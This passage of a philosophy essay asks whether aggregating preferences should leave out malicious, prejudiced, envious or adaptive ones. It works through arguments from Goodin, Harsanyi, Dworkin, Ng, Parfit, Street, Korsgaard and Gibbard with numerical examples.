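A simpler way to protect the victim is to forbid public humiliations, however much total satisfaction they would produce. Goodin calls such a rule an output filter, because it rules out a result. Constitutional rights mostly work this way. An input filter keeps certain preferences out of the calculation, and Goodin thinks we need one even where we already have rights.

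One of his reasons is that hostile preferences also affect options that aren't forbidden. Suppose the law protects Williams's despised minority from expulsion, and the town now has to choose a site for a rubbish dump. Putting it beside the minority's street would reduce the satisfaction of 100 people there by 2 each, or 200 in all. Putting it beside another street would reduce the satisfaction of 100 people by 1.5 each, or 150 in all. If 10,000 prejudiced citizens each gain 0.01 from seeing the minority get the dump, the totals are −100 and −150, and the dump goes beside the minority's street. If their prejudice is excluded, the totals are −200 and −150, and the dump goes beside the other street. The town could instead forbid every option that prejudice might influence, but Goodin notes that this would also prevent people's decent preferences about those options from counting.

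Goodin's other reason is that we show people disrespect through our motives as well as our actions. He thinks a state therefore humiliates someone when it treats other citizens' wish to degrade him as a consideration, even if it then finds that his rights prevent it from acting on that wish.

Goodin suggests a modest practical measure. Legislatures already forbid members to insult one another in debate, and he would extend that protection to citizens, so that nobody could defend a bill on the floor by appealing to contempt for a racial group. Legislators could still vote as their prejudiced constituents wished, so the dump might still go beside the minority's street, though no one could give the real reason in the chamber. Goodin admits that this is little more than "a polite fiction" but defends it because he thinks dignity depends largely on symbols and gestures. That may be true, but the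 preference would keep its full weight in the vote, so the measure wouldn't exclude it in a way that protects victims.

### Malice, status and punishment

Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences clearly includes the spectators' preferences. He still counts malicious people such as the spectators as members of the moral community, but he holds that the malicious part of their personality has no claim to be considered.

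Envy is a harder case. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* illustrates Dworkin's distinction with my wish to be rich, which counts, and my wish that someone else be poor, which doesn't. It adds that critics doubt whether there is a clear line between the two kinds. A wish to be richer than someone else shows why. Suppose Ann cares about her income, a, and also about how far it exceeds Bob's income, b, so that her utility is

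a + 0.5(a − b) = 1.5a − 0.5b.

The first expression describes Ann as wanting money and status, while the second describes her as wanting money and wanting Bob to have less of it. Because the two expressions are equal, she would make the same choices under either description.

Now suppose the third party can give £10 to Ann or £12 to Bob, who cares only about his own income.

| | £10 to Ann | £12 to Bob |
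|---|---|---|
| Total if everything counts | 15 | 6 |
| Total without Ann's wish that Bob have less, −0.5b | 15 | 12 |
| Total without Ann's wish for status, 0.5(a − b) | 10 | 12 |

Ann gets the money if the third party removes only the hostile term, but Bob gets it if the third party removes the whole wish for status. So someone who has decided to exclude envy still has to decide how much of Ann's utility is envy.

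Many people want status because it brings them jobs or admirers, and would not mind Bob prospering if that left these unaffected. An envious person would be pleased by Bob's loss even if they gained nothing from it. A woman who wants to rank above Bob for its own sake fits neither description, because his being lower is part of ranking above him. It seems best to remove her whole status term. If Bob cared about the gap as much as she does, his 0.5(b − a) would cancel her 0.5(a − b) and status would drop out of the total anyway. Removing the term prevents people from gaining an advantage by caring about rank more than their neighbours do.

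A wish for punishment also resembles malice without clearly being malice. A woman whose burglar is on trial may want him locked up so that he can't come back, which is a preference about her own safety. She may also want him to suffer because he deserves it, even if his suffering benefits nobody. She then wants harm for its own sake, as a sadist does. Unlike a sadist, though, she would stop wanting it if she learned that the police had arrested the wrong man. Harsanyi lists resentment among the antisocial preferences, so he would presumably exclude her wish that the burglar suffer.

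A good reason not to add up such wishes, malicious or not, is that a burglar's sentence could then depend on how many people had read about him. Suppose an extra year in prison would lower the burglar's satisfaction by 50, and a million newspaper readers would each gain 0.001 from knowing that he was serving it. Their gains total 1,000, so adding up satisfaction implies that he should serve the year, while an equally guilty burglar whom no newspaper had mentioned should be released. People who believe in deserved punishment ought to find this strange too, since they think the sentence should depend on the crime. The third party can refuse to count what they want and still consider their argument that burglars deserve longer sentences.

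### Dworkin's objection and Hart's reply

Dworkin would exclude much more than malice. Suppose Ann and Bob are competing for one university place, which would give either of them 5 units of satisfaction, and three people who are fond of Ann would each gain 1 unit if she got it. Counting every preference gives 8 for Ann and 5 for Bob. Dworkin objects that Bob's chances then depend on how much other people like him, and not just on the competing claims to the place. He thinks that utilitarianism is appealing because it treats everyone's wishes equally, and that external preferences corrupt this equality.

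Chang reports that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered the charge of double counting with one of "undercounting": leaving out some of what Ann's three friends want seems to deny them equal concern. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting begs the question, because the friends' wishes are an improper second count of Ann's only if we have already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument rather than to make it.

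Hart is right that each friend's preference is counted only once. Personal preferences can also give someone an advantage for being popular. If the three people liked Ann's violin playing instead of Ann herself, they could gain just as much, and Dworkin would have to count their preferences as personal, but Bob would still lose. So if Bob has a complaint only in the first case, it must be about the attitude behind the preferences.

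Dworkin's fuller argument does concern attitudes. He considers a Nazi who prefers that Jews have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarian officials must weigh everybody's preferences on the same scale, so they have to reject the Nazi's theory that Jews' preferences should count for less. Dworkin concludes that they can't be neutral towards a preference that rests on this theory, because the theory competes with utilitarianism as an account of how much each person's preferences should count.

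Chang doubts there is a contradiction here. A utilitarian can think a theory is false, try to talk people out of it, and still count the satisfaction of those who hold it, as Kaplow and Shavell do with tastes for fairness. The utilitarian's position is still awkward, because the best policy then depends partly on which false theories are popular. Dworkin's argument also excludes too much. It would rule out the preferences of Rawls's followers because his theory of justice competes with utilitarianism, even though that theory is far from Nazism.

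It also excludes too little. The ten spectators have no theory about their victim. They may agree that he matters as much as they do and still want to watch, so none of their beliefs competes with utilitarianism. Chang notices the same gap in the case of a man who simply feels more sympathy for members of his own race. To fill it, he appeals to an ideal observer who is committed to equal concern for everyone and disregards any interest that consists in caring about people unequally. This excludes both the man's favouritism and the spectators' cruelty, but it relies on a moral ideal instead of a claim about logical consistency.

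Dworkin thought that votes can't show which preferences are external, so instead of expecting officials to sort preferences one by one, he proposed rights to protect the liberties that external preferences are likely to defeat. In a 1979 essay that Nino (1992) reprints in *Rights*, Hart points out that a society would then have fewer rights the more tolerant it became. Once prejudice against homosexuality had faded, the right to sexual freedom would have nothing to correct and would disappear. The argument also wouldn't give anyone a right against a tyrant who cared about neither votes nor the general welfare.

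Hart's objection shows that Dworkin's version of exclusion depends on a procedure that combines preferences, because without one there is no calculation for external preferences to corrupt. The procedure needn't be utilitarian addition, since Dworkin has the same complaint against majority voting, which he considers its nearest practical equivalent.

### Personal preferences that rest on prejudice or principle

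Dworkin excludes some preferences that appear to be about a person's own life. If a white man wants to spend his time only among white people because he has contempt for black people, Dworkin calls this preference parasitic, as Hart explains, and excludes both the preference and the contempt. Dworkin would still count the preference of a law school applicant who merely wants less competition.

Chang objects that excluding parasitic preferences would also exclude some admirable ones. Dworkin says that he would not count the preference of an ascetic who wants less for himself so that others can have more. Another example is a woman who recycles out of conviction. Suppose she loses 3 in leisure, others gain 2, and she gains 4 in satisfaction at having done it. The total is 2 + 4 − 3 = 3. If we leave out her satisfaction because it derives from her political views, the total is −1, and a planner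 has a reason to discourage her. Kaplow and Shavell make a similar point with an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the fee alone but loves to please an audience. If that pleasure doesn't count, she should stay at home. Chang presumes that Dworkin didn't intend these results.

Chang proposes to count a moral or political conviction when it shapes what someone wants for himself, and to exclude it when it concerns how others should live. The recycler's and the singer's satisfactions therefore still count. A person who disapproves of pornography may ask not to see it in the street, but his disapproval is no reason to stop other people from looking at it at home.

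The remedy works less well in the white man's case if he says he merely wants not to encounter black people in the park, because that too is an experience he wants for himself. Chang could reply that the man can have this experience only if somebody keeps other people out. But a street without pornography also requires somebody to tell shopkeepers what to display. If the difference is that exclusion from a park is a much greater burden, his preference is outweighed rather than excluded, and it could still prevail if enough people shared it. If the difference is his contempt, the third party has to examine motives even when a preference is about the agent's own life.

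A third party will often find more than one motive behind a preference. Dworkin allows limits on the public display of pornography partly because he thinks nobody can separate moral condemnation of it from simple distaste. In the money-burning experiments, it was similarly hard to separate envy from concern about fairness. A third party who has to guess may undo the protection that exclusion was meant to give. If she assumes that half of each spectator's satisfaction is innocent when none of it is, seventeen spectators keep a total gain of 17 × 0.5 = 8.5, which again outweighs the victim's loss. If she excludes too much, she ignores people who had good reasons for what they wanted.

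### Laundering preferences with other preferences

Goodin hopes to avoid judging people's preferences by an outside standard. He argues that we learn little about a person from her ranking of outcomes, and that once we know why she wants something and what else she wants, we may find that her own preferences justify ignoring some of them.

This is easiest when her choices misrepresent what she prefers. Someone who has repeatedly tried to give up smoking doesn't show a preference for smoking by lighting another cigarette. But correcting such mistakes only gives us Harsanyi's idealised preferences. It doesn't exclude what the spectators prefer, because the spectators have made no mistake.

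People might also agree to a truce in which each gives up interfering in others' lives if everyone else does the same. Goodin counts implicit and hypothetical agreements as well as actual ones. Whether the spectators would agree depends on what they stand to gain or lose. If all eleven people had an equal chance of being the victim, they would be in the position of Harsanyi's impartial observer, who expects to gain from the humiliation, so they would have no self-interested reason to ban it. If the victim lost 12 instead of 8, they would each expect to lose and would agree to the truce. The prejudiced majority in Williams's example, who will never belong to the minority, have even less reason to agree. We could ask what they would agree to if they didn't know who they were, but then we would be overriding their actual preferences in the name of impartiality.

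A spectator may be ashamed of enjoying other people's humiliation and wish that he didn't. By ignoring that enjoyment, the third party would satisfy his preference about his own preferences. Goodin acknowledges a difficulty in a footnote. If preferences differ only in strength, there is no reason for a weak wish to be a better person to outweigh a strong wish to watch. We have to say that the wish to be better has more authority, perhaps because it is part of the man's image of himself. The argument also doesn't apply to a spectator who is proud of his cruelty, since he has no such wish.

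Goodin's most ingenious argument is addressed to the sadist. It starts from Jon Elster's account of a paradox in Hegel. A master who treats his slave as a thing gets no satisfaction from the slave's recognition, much as a country would get none from diplomatic recognition by its own colony. Goodin argues that, similarly, a sadist finds kicking a man more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society recognises that a man has greater dignity. If public policy treated men like dogs, the sadist would lose what he enjoys. His cruelty therefore implies a preference that public policy should respect human dignity, and a third party who refuses his request serves this deeper preference.

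The argument doesn't seem to work. The sadist needs people in general to have dignity while he violates it in this instance. A pickpocket likewise depends on the existence of property, but it doesn't follow that he would prefer to be stopped. At most, the sadist has a reason to oppose making humiliation so common that it loses its effect. Also, some sadists care only about pain and would be just as happy hurting the dog.

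Goodin's remaining reason for excluding preferences comes from Harsanyi, who argues that if we add up preferences out of sympathy for people, that sympathy can't oblige us to serve cruelty. Goodin presents this as part of the logic of aggregation. It is the only one of his reasons that applies to a well-informed, unashamed sadist whatever else the sadist wants.

Goodin also thinks that people do much of the laundering themselves when they make decisions together. Observers of village meetings in Thailand found that people often voted differently on public works than they had said they would, because the community's interests became more important to them during the discussion. In a large election, a single vote has almost no chance of deciding the result, so Goodin argues that people use it to take a moral stand instead of to pursue their own advantage. He concedes that "principled malevolence"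 would survive, since a moral stand can be hateful. Someone whose vote will change nothing can also indulge a prejudice without suffering for it.

### Counting welfare instead of preferences

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng revives the charge of double counting in a form that Hart's reply doesn't answer. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng (1999) argues that the third party should add up people's happiness, which he also calls their welfare, rather than the satisfaction of their preferences. Ng (1990) calls the two approaches "welfare welfarism" and "preference welfarism". The first makes the goodness of an outcome depend on welfare levels w₁, …, wₙ, and the second on utilities u₁, …, uₙ.

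He gives an example with two people, whom we can call Ann and Bob. Ann's utility is her own welfare. Bob cares half as much about Ann's welfare as about his own, so his utility is his welfare plus 0.5 times hers.

| Outcome | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

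Total welfare is higher in x, but total utility is higher in y. Ng thinks x is clearly better. The sum of utilities counts Ann's welfare one and a half times, once through her own preferences and half through Bob's, but counts Bob's welfare only once. Bob himself prefers x, even with his concern for Ann included, so counting that concern in the total favors an outcome he thinks is worse.

Hart could still say that Bob's concern for Ann is one of Bob's own preferences, and that a preference utilitarian is committed to satisfying preferences, not to distributing welfare fairly. But Ng is asking why we would add up satisfaction in the first place, not what preference utilitarians are committed to. If we add it up because we care how people's lives go for them, his objection is a good one.

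Ng distinguishes between minding and concern. Bob minds about Ann if her happiness makes him happier. That added happiness is part of his own welfare and counts in full. Bob has a concern for Ann if he would choose what is better for her even if it made him less happy overall. Ng excludes only concern, because the sum already includes Ann's welfare.

Economists have told Ng that such concern is impossible, since anyone who makes a sacrifice must enjoy making it. He replies with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. Button A sends you to a paradise worth 1,000 trillion units of happiness and everyone else to hell. Button B sends you to a paradise worth 999 trillion and everyone else somewhere pleasant. You will forget the choice immediately, so you will feel neither guilt nor pride. Most people would press B, and they can't be doing it for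 their own happiness.

The distinction doesn't solve the problem of cruelty. Carlsmith's distant sadists never learn whether anyone suffers in the desert, so satisfying their wish adds nothing to their welfare and Ng ignores it. But the ten spectators enjoy what they see, and their enjoyment is welfare, so it still outweighs the victim's loss. The prejudiced majority's distress at living near a minority counts too. Ng says only that we may have to disregard such feelings because of practical difficulties and bad side effects, which is close to Hare's position. *Repugnant Desires and the Two-Tier Conception of Utility* (1994) presents the objection from vile satisfactions as applying to theories based on pleasure as well as those based on desire.

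### Whether to leave out kindness

Dworkin would have us ignore external preferences even when they are benevolent. Ng objects with the example of a mother who loses her child. Her grief may be worse for her than hunger, and it would be absurd to ignore it because her wish was about someone else. Dworkin could reply that the death also deprives her of something in her own life, but Ng thinks we can always change the example so that her preference is wholly about the child and her suffering is just as real.

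Impartial kindness makes no difference to the ranking. Suppose each of n people has a utility equal to his own welfare plus a tenth of everybody's total welfare, W. Adding up their utilities gives

W + n × 0.1W = (1 + 0.1n)W,

which ranks outcomes exactly as W does. Only partial kindness can change which outcome has the highest total, so the dispute is really about parents, friends and people who favour their own kind.

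The case for exclusion is strong when officials distribute something that belongs to everyone. If a town has one job to offer, a wish that it go to Ann because she is white harms Bob as much as a wish that he not get it because he is black. Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences includes the second wish but not the first. It seems right that officials should ignore both, as well as the mayor's wish to give the job to his nephew out of affection.

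But ignoring people's concern for others can also prevent them from acting on it. Suppose a mother and her daughter are both ill and there is one dose of medicine, which would give the mother 6 units of welfare or the daughter 5. The mother cares about her daughter's welfare one and a half times as much as her own, so she values her daughter's recovery at 7.5. Both want the daughter to have the dose, but a third party who maximises total welfare would give it to the mother. Ng would in practice leave most family decisions to parents for convenience. A better reason is that the mother may give up her own claim. The third party can ignore her affection when deciding what each person is entitled to, and then let her give her share away.

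Grief is harder to deal with. Ng imagines that a lottery will decide which of two women must die. One has no close friends and the other has many relatives who love her. Most people will hope that the second survives, because her death would cause more suffering, and Ng thinks they are right. That hope is sensible before the draw, but a hospital rule based on it would give lonely patients less chance of treatment because nobody would miss them, which is the kind of inequality that worried Dworkin. Someone who counts welfare can't easily accept the hope and reject the rule, except by pointing to the rule's side effects.

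### Whether goodwill is a principled reason

In a 1977 passage that Goodin quotes, Harsanyi argues that our interest in satisfying other people's preferences rests entirely on human sympathy. He therefore excludes malicious preferences, since sympathy can hardly require us to help sadists cause needless suffering, even if a very large number of them would greatly enjoy it.

A reader might reasonably suspect that Harsanyi invented this exception to save the theory, because it removes the preferences that make the sum give a monstrous answer. He also had no general test for which preferences to exclude. He notes that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without a clear criterion. Harsanyi says that a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major advance, but leaves the task for another occasion.

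The suspicion that Harsanyi's exception was designed only for sadists isn't entirely fair. If a friend asks for help in tormenting his neighbour, most of us feel no obligation to help him, rather than a slight one that the neighbour's suffering outweighs. Harsanyi's account of goodwill explains why. It also had consequences that he didn't at first accept, and that an exception only for sadists would not have had. If goodwill has to be equal towards everyone, it conflicts with favouritism as well as with malice. In 1982 he still thought that people's special concern for their families and friends should count. By 1988, Chang reports, he had come to agree with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

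A more serious problem is that his conclusion is stronger than his premise. The premise that goodwill towards X can't oblige me to help him hurt Y limits what I must do for X, but it doesn't imply that X's satisfaction is worth nothing when nobody gets hurt. Smart's castaway harms no one by imagining his enemies in agony, and someone who wished him well might be glad he had found some amusement. The premise also doesn't justify ignoring the distress of a prejudiced majority. Goodwill seems to give us a reason to relieve that distress by some means other than removing the minority.

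Goodwill often requires us to help one person in a way that hurts another. If I coach X for a job that Y needs, I may do Y a great deal of harm. The sadist's request is different because harm is its purpose. A third party who cares only about how well people fare has no reason to consider this difference. Harsanyi supplies a reason by describing people as members of a community who owe each other a certain attitude, but this is an additional moral idea, and it makes the goodness of an outcome depend on something besides utilities.

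Harsanyi's theorems don't supply the idea of excluding preferences about other people. The philosopher Eric Rakowski objected that a utilitarianism without these external preferences abandons its own motivating idea. Chang replies that this depends on what the motivating idea was. If it was to choose as a self-interested person would without knowing who she will be, Rakowski is right, since such a person would allow the humiliation. If it was to choose as an observer with equal concern for everybody would, excluding the preference carries out the idea. Harsanyi relied on both, using the first to argue for adding up satisfaction and something like the second to decide which preferences to leave out.

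So goodwill is a principled reason for refusing to serve malice, but it doesn't come from the argument for adding up satisfaction or depend on adding it up. A mediator who has never added up anyone's satisfaction could refuse to help X hurt Y for the same reason, though she would need it less often because she isn't computing a total.

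## Whether a preference can fail to be a value

A third party who acts from goodwill has a reason not to serve the ten spectators who want to see a stranger humiliated. That reason concerns what she owes to people, so it leaves open whether anything is wrong with the spectators' preference itself. Some preferences may be worthless, not just unwelcome to others. If theirs is, satisfying it adds nothing to the value of an outcome, and she needs no special rule to exclude it. But it is hard to say what could make a preference worthless, since the person who has it really does want it satisfied.

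### Preferences that rest on a mistake

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi defends a principle of preference autonomy, on which a person's own wants are the final test of what is good or bad for him. He agrees that people can want things that are bad for them, but he thinks this can only mean that what they are trying to get conflicts with their own deeper preferences. In an example of Bernard Williams's, a man wants to drink what is in a bottle because he believes it is gin, but it is petrol. He wants gin, so a friend who takes the bottle away is serving his preference.

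Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, says that the dominant preference theory among philosophers is now the view that only well-informed preferences determine how well someone's life goes. He traces this view back to Mill. The American philosopher Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly reflected on the relevant facts. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him in childhood might lose the aversion by dwelling on how few dogs bite. Peter Railton, also an American philosopher, asked what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would upset his stomach. An informed Lonnie would want him to want water instead. Railton distinguishes the two selves because information can remove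 a desire that the uninformed person ought to keep. Someone who knew every street in a city would not want a map, but would want her ignorant self to buy one. Some writers on AI propose a collective version, coherent extrapolated volition, in which a system would act on what humanity would want if it were better informed.

People may also have to revise preferences that involve no factual error, because the preferences are inconsistent with each other. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, discusses an example by Richard Zeckhauser. Suppose you have to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber pistol, but can pay to remove it, raising your chance of survival from 5/6 to 1. Now suppose there are four bullets, and you can pay to remove one, raising your chance from 1/3 to 1/2. Most people say they would pay less in the second case.

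But the four-bullet game offers the same chances as a game with two rounds. In the first round you face three bullets and can't remove any. If you survive, you face two bullets and can pay to remove both. Your overall chance of surviving is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 if you don't pay and 1/2 if you do. Emptying the pistol must be worth more when it holds two bullets than when it holds one, so you should pay more in the four-bullet game. Gibbard accepts the argument but acknowledges that experts dispute the principles behind it. Even if the argument succeeds, it applies equally to a woman who wants to live so that she can look after her children and to one who wants to live so that she can torment them. Coherence restricts how a person's preferences fit together, so two people with opposite aims can both be coherent.

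Saying more about the ideal conditions can't by itself settle whether a third party should exclude cruel preferences. Harsanyi's test requires "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice", and perhaps nobody in that state would want to watch a man suffer. But Gibbard explains that calling conditions ideal already involves judging that choices made in them should be trusted. In his example, two canoes have capsized, and a father on the river bank can rescue either his daughter from the far one or two strangers' children from the near one. Suppose psychologists established that we would all, if calm and fully informed, judge that he should save his daughter. We could conclude that he should only if we also held that judgements made in that condition should be trusted. So a third party who includes sympathy among the ideal conditions can correct the spectators' preference, but only because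 she has already decided that people without sympathy choose badly.

### Preferences that come from resignation

A preference can be well informed and still be suspect because of how it formed. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls preferences adaptive when people unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. Suppose a town bars women from paid work, and the ban has led a woman who would have valued a job at 5 to value it at 0. If the town lifts the ban, total satisfaction doesn't change, because she no longer wants a job. More information may not bring the wish back, since she may already know exactly what the jobs are like.

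Elster didn't distrust adjustments that people choose, as when a Stoic trains himself to want less. He suggested that people who do this tend to think more highly of what they can have, whereas resigned people think less of what they can't have. Another test is to ask whether the woman would still prefer to stay at home if the jobs were open to her. But she might go on preferring it out of habit, so a reliable answer may take years, and a legislator has to decide now whether to lift the ban.

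Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, accepts that coercion, oppression or an unduly limiting environment may discredit the preferences they produce, but he argues that a conflict remains even without these influences. He considers Richard Arneson's proposal to measure people's welfare by what they would want for themselves after ideal deliberation. In one example, Paul is an artist who could go to business school, knowing that it would give him a banker's tastes. On a scale from 0 (the worst life) to 1 (the best), Paul now rates the life of a struggling artist at 0.8 and that of a successful banker with a banker's tastes at 0.3. But if he becomes that banker, he will rate his new life at 1.

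If we judge by Paul's present preferences, he should remain an artist, because 0.8 is more than 0.3. If we judge each life by the preferences he would have while living it, he should become a banker, because 1 is more than 0.8. He is fully informed and free from pressure at both times, so correcting for ignorance or pressure doesn't settle which preferences to use. Voorhoeve argues that either choice has a serious drawback. Using the later preferences neglects Paul's interest in deciding what sort of person to be, and using the earlier ones judges the banker by values now alien to him. Voorhoeve takes these drawbacks as a reason to replace preference satisfaction as a public measure of welfare with a list of goods that people with many different outlooks can recognise.

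Looking at how people came to have cruel preferences might discredit some of them. If one of the ten spectators learned to enjoy humiliation from a father who beat him, we might treat that enjoyment as a symptom of what he went through. But some people hate injustice because they have suffered it, and nobody would exclude that preference. Looking at history also wouldn't discredit the preference of a spectator who had a happy childhood and simply finds humiliation funny.

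### An emperor who makes no mistakes

In 1999 Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who had a reputation for sadism. This Caligula wants above all to make others suffer. He has no false beliefs, and he can picture exactly what his victims feel. Brandt would ask him to reflect on their suffering repeatedly and vividly, but he may enjoy doing so. He isn't in a passing rage or compensating for something he couldn't have. He isn't ashamed of himself either, so none of his other preferences gives us a reason to ignore this one.

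Correction therefore doesn't weaken Caligula's preference, and may strengthen it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a man is possible and, if he is, whether he is making a mistake of some other kind. Realists hold that what is worth wanting doesn't depend on what anybody wants, so they think he is mistaken about it. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard think he can't be coherent. Subjectivists such as Sharon Street accept that he could be coherent, and that his reasons would then differ from ours.

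### Indifference to pain on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit supported the realist answer with a case that involves no cruelty. A man cares about his future pain as everyone does, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation on a Tuesday than a mild headache on any other day. He has no superstition about Tuesdays. He knows that the operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will be the one in pain, and when the day comes he will mind it as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. If so, a preference can be defective even though its owner has made no factual error.

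Street replied with an essay defending the man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her argument and tries to answer it. If the man's attitude changes at midnight, he arranges the operation on Monday and tries to escape it on Tuesday. He is then less like one irrational person than like two people with conflicting preferences, and we might object that the Monday man treats the Tuesday man badly. Street also imagines Indy, who doesn't change his mind at midnight. Because of some odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain once a week, as a monk might from the heat of burning coals. He doesn't suffer from Tuesday's pain in the ordinary way, so it makes sense for him to schedule operations for that day.

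The reply is that Indy isn't the man Parfit described. If we locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. He might be responding to how the pain feels, not to the day. To test whether he is indifferent to Tuesdays, we need the pain to feel the same every day. Suppose Indy must choose whether a machine gives him moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday. Before the Tuesday suffering, the machine would trick him into believing that it was Wednesday, so that he didn't become detached. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

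This restores Parfit's case, but the claim that the man is irrational still rests on intuition, as *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* acknowledges. Street could accept that the man would choose the intense suffering and insist that he is merely strange.

The step from the Tuesday man to Caligula is also large. The Tuesday man draws an arbitrary line within his own life, while Caligula draws one between himself and others, as nearly everyone does to some extent. A realist must also claim that everyone has a reason to oppose suffering, no matter whose it is. She might argue that my agony is bad because of how it feels, and that the feeling doesn't depend on its being mine. This is plausible, but an egoist will answer that he objects to his agony because he will be the one who feels it.

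A bolder realist could deny that Caligula fully understands his victims. On this argument, fully understanding someone's suffering requires calling up something like the feeling itself. Being pleased with that feeling as a whole would ease it, just as someone who came to welcome her own grief would grieve less. So if Caligula is delighted, he doesn't fully understand the suffering that delights him. Even if this is right, he can understand enough to be an expert torturer. The realist would need another argument to show that he is wrong to stop there, given that he has no interest in understanding more.

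The main objection to realism is that it seems mysterious how we could know the facts it requires. Gibbard describes people as organisms that natural selection equipped to keep track of lions and one another, and to control their resentment. He finds nothing in such organisms that could detect facts outside nature, and he thinks we shouldn't take seriously the idea of an inner eye that sees them. Realists often reply that mathematical knowledge is just as puzzling. Gibbard answers that our ability to do arithmetic belongs with our ability to count the pebbles in a basket correctly, so it isn't mysterious that evolved creatures have it.

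Gibbard concedes that if you keep asking people why they chose as they did, they eventually give a reason they can't justify further, such as that they would suffer. He thinks nobody could plan coherently without trusting some convictions of this kind. A realist can then ask why we should trust the conviction that our own suffering matters but not the conviction, which many people hold just as firmly, that a stranger's suffering matters too.

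### Whether valuing anything commits us to valuing people

Korsgaard argues that Caligula goes wrong, but she doesn't rely on facts that we would need a special faculty to detect. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she starts from people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. A woman who wants to stay in bed while her baby is crying may ask this, and answer it as a mother. Korsgaard calls such a description of oneself a practical identity, and thinks that our reasons come from these identities. The woman might have had different identities, and could give up some of the ones she has. But she needs at least one as long as she acts for reasons, because she is a creature who has to decide which of her desires to act on. Korsgaard calls this feature her "humanity". She argues that the woman treats her own humanity as valuable whenever she treats anything as worth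 doing, because all her other reasons depend on it.

So far this gives each person a reason to value herself, but not other people. Korsgaard extends the argument to others by arguing that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You can't hear his question as mere noise. You would object if you were in his place, and you would think your objection gave your tormentor a reason to stop, so you must admit that his objection gives you a reason to stop.

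If this works, it is the most satisfying answer to the spectators, because it shows that what they want is wrong by a commitment they already have. But Caligula seems able to resist it. He can agree that he would object to being tortured, and that his victim has excellent reasons to fight back. In the same way, a chess player can see why her opponent should take her queen without thinking that she has any reason to help. Caligula would want a tormentor to stop, but he needn't think that his objection would give the tormentor a reason to do so.

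Caligula may also reject the earlier step, from valuing something to valuing himself. Someone who loves a stretch of coast thinks the coast matters, but needn't think it matters because she loves it. Caligula might likewise care about producing suffering and regard himself as a useful means of producing it. Korsgaard would say that he then can't explain why suffering is worth producing. But if Gibbard is right that everyone's reasons end in something they give weight to for no further reason, Caligula is in the same position as the rest of us. Korsgaard's argument has more force against most actual sadists, who complain when someone wrongs them and expect others to see that the complaint is just.

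### If Caligula is coherent

Street agrees with Korsgaard that nothing would be valuable if nobody valued anything, but she denies that reasoning by itself commits a person to any particular values. She thinks a person's reasons depend on the values they start with and on how well those values stand up to scrutiny from their other values. People can be mistaken about their reasons, but only by standards that follow from their own outlook, so on this view a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torturing people would have reason to do it.

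Street's best-known argument for subjectivism concerns the origin of our values. Darwin remarked that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Natural selection favoured whatever attitudes helped our ancestors leave descendants. If there are facts about value that don't depend on our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if this process had led us to them. If value comes from our attitudes instead, there is no coincidence to explain. Realists can reply that evolution also gave us the ability to reason, which takes us well beyond what helped our ancestors, as it does in physics. But Street can answer that this reasoning can start only from the values that evolution and upbringing gave us.

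The main objection to Street's view is what it implies about Caligula. Ronald Dworkin thought realism was more plausible than its rivals even if it couldn't answer Street's challenge, because only realism supports the conviction that torture is wrong whoever does it and whatever they value. A person may reasonably be more confident that torture is wrong in this sense than of any premise in an argument about evolution.

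A subjectivist can answer that when we imagine Caligula, we probably imagine an ordinary cruel man. Such a man also wants friends, and wants people to trust him and treat him fairly, so his own outlook gives us grounds to criticise his cruelty. If we remove everything that conflicts with the cruelty, we are left with something more like a dangerous alien than a wicked neighbour. Our own values give us good reason to lock it up, and it is less shocking that we can't persuade it to change. This answer works for Caligula, but it works less well for the spectators, who may be ordinary people with one small cruel pleasure. A spectator who hates bullying at work may be inconsistent in enjoying cruelty, but one who has only ever been kind to his friends and family need not be.

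Gibbard offers a way to condemn Caligula without accepting the realist's account of condemnation. He holds that thinking about what someone ought to do is a kind of planning. We can plan for situations we will never be in, such as being Brutus on the Ides of March. We can also plan for being Caligula, and decide to spare the victims. Someone who says that Caligula ought not to torture people is expressing such a plan. She means it to apply to him whatever he wants, so she isn't just reporting that she dislikes torture. But Gibbard says that his theory leaves room for any coherent answer to a moral question, and Caligula's answer may be coherent too. She can say that he is wrong, but she can't prove it in a way he would have to accept.

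### Carlsmith's dilemma

Subjectivism also creates a problem for people who want to help others. Carlsmith considers a subjectivist who wants to be equally helpful to everybody. She knows what each agent prefers, but she has no independent fact about what is good for them to go by. So if she serves only some of their preferences, she has to use her own values to choose which.

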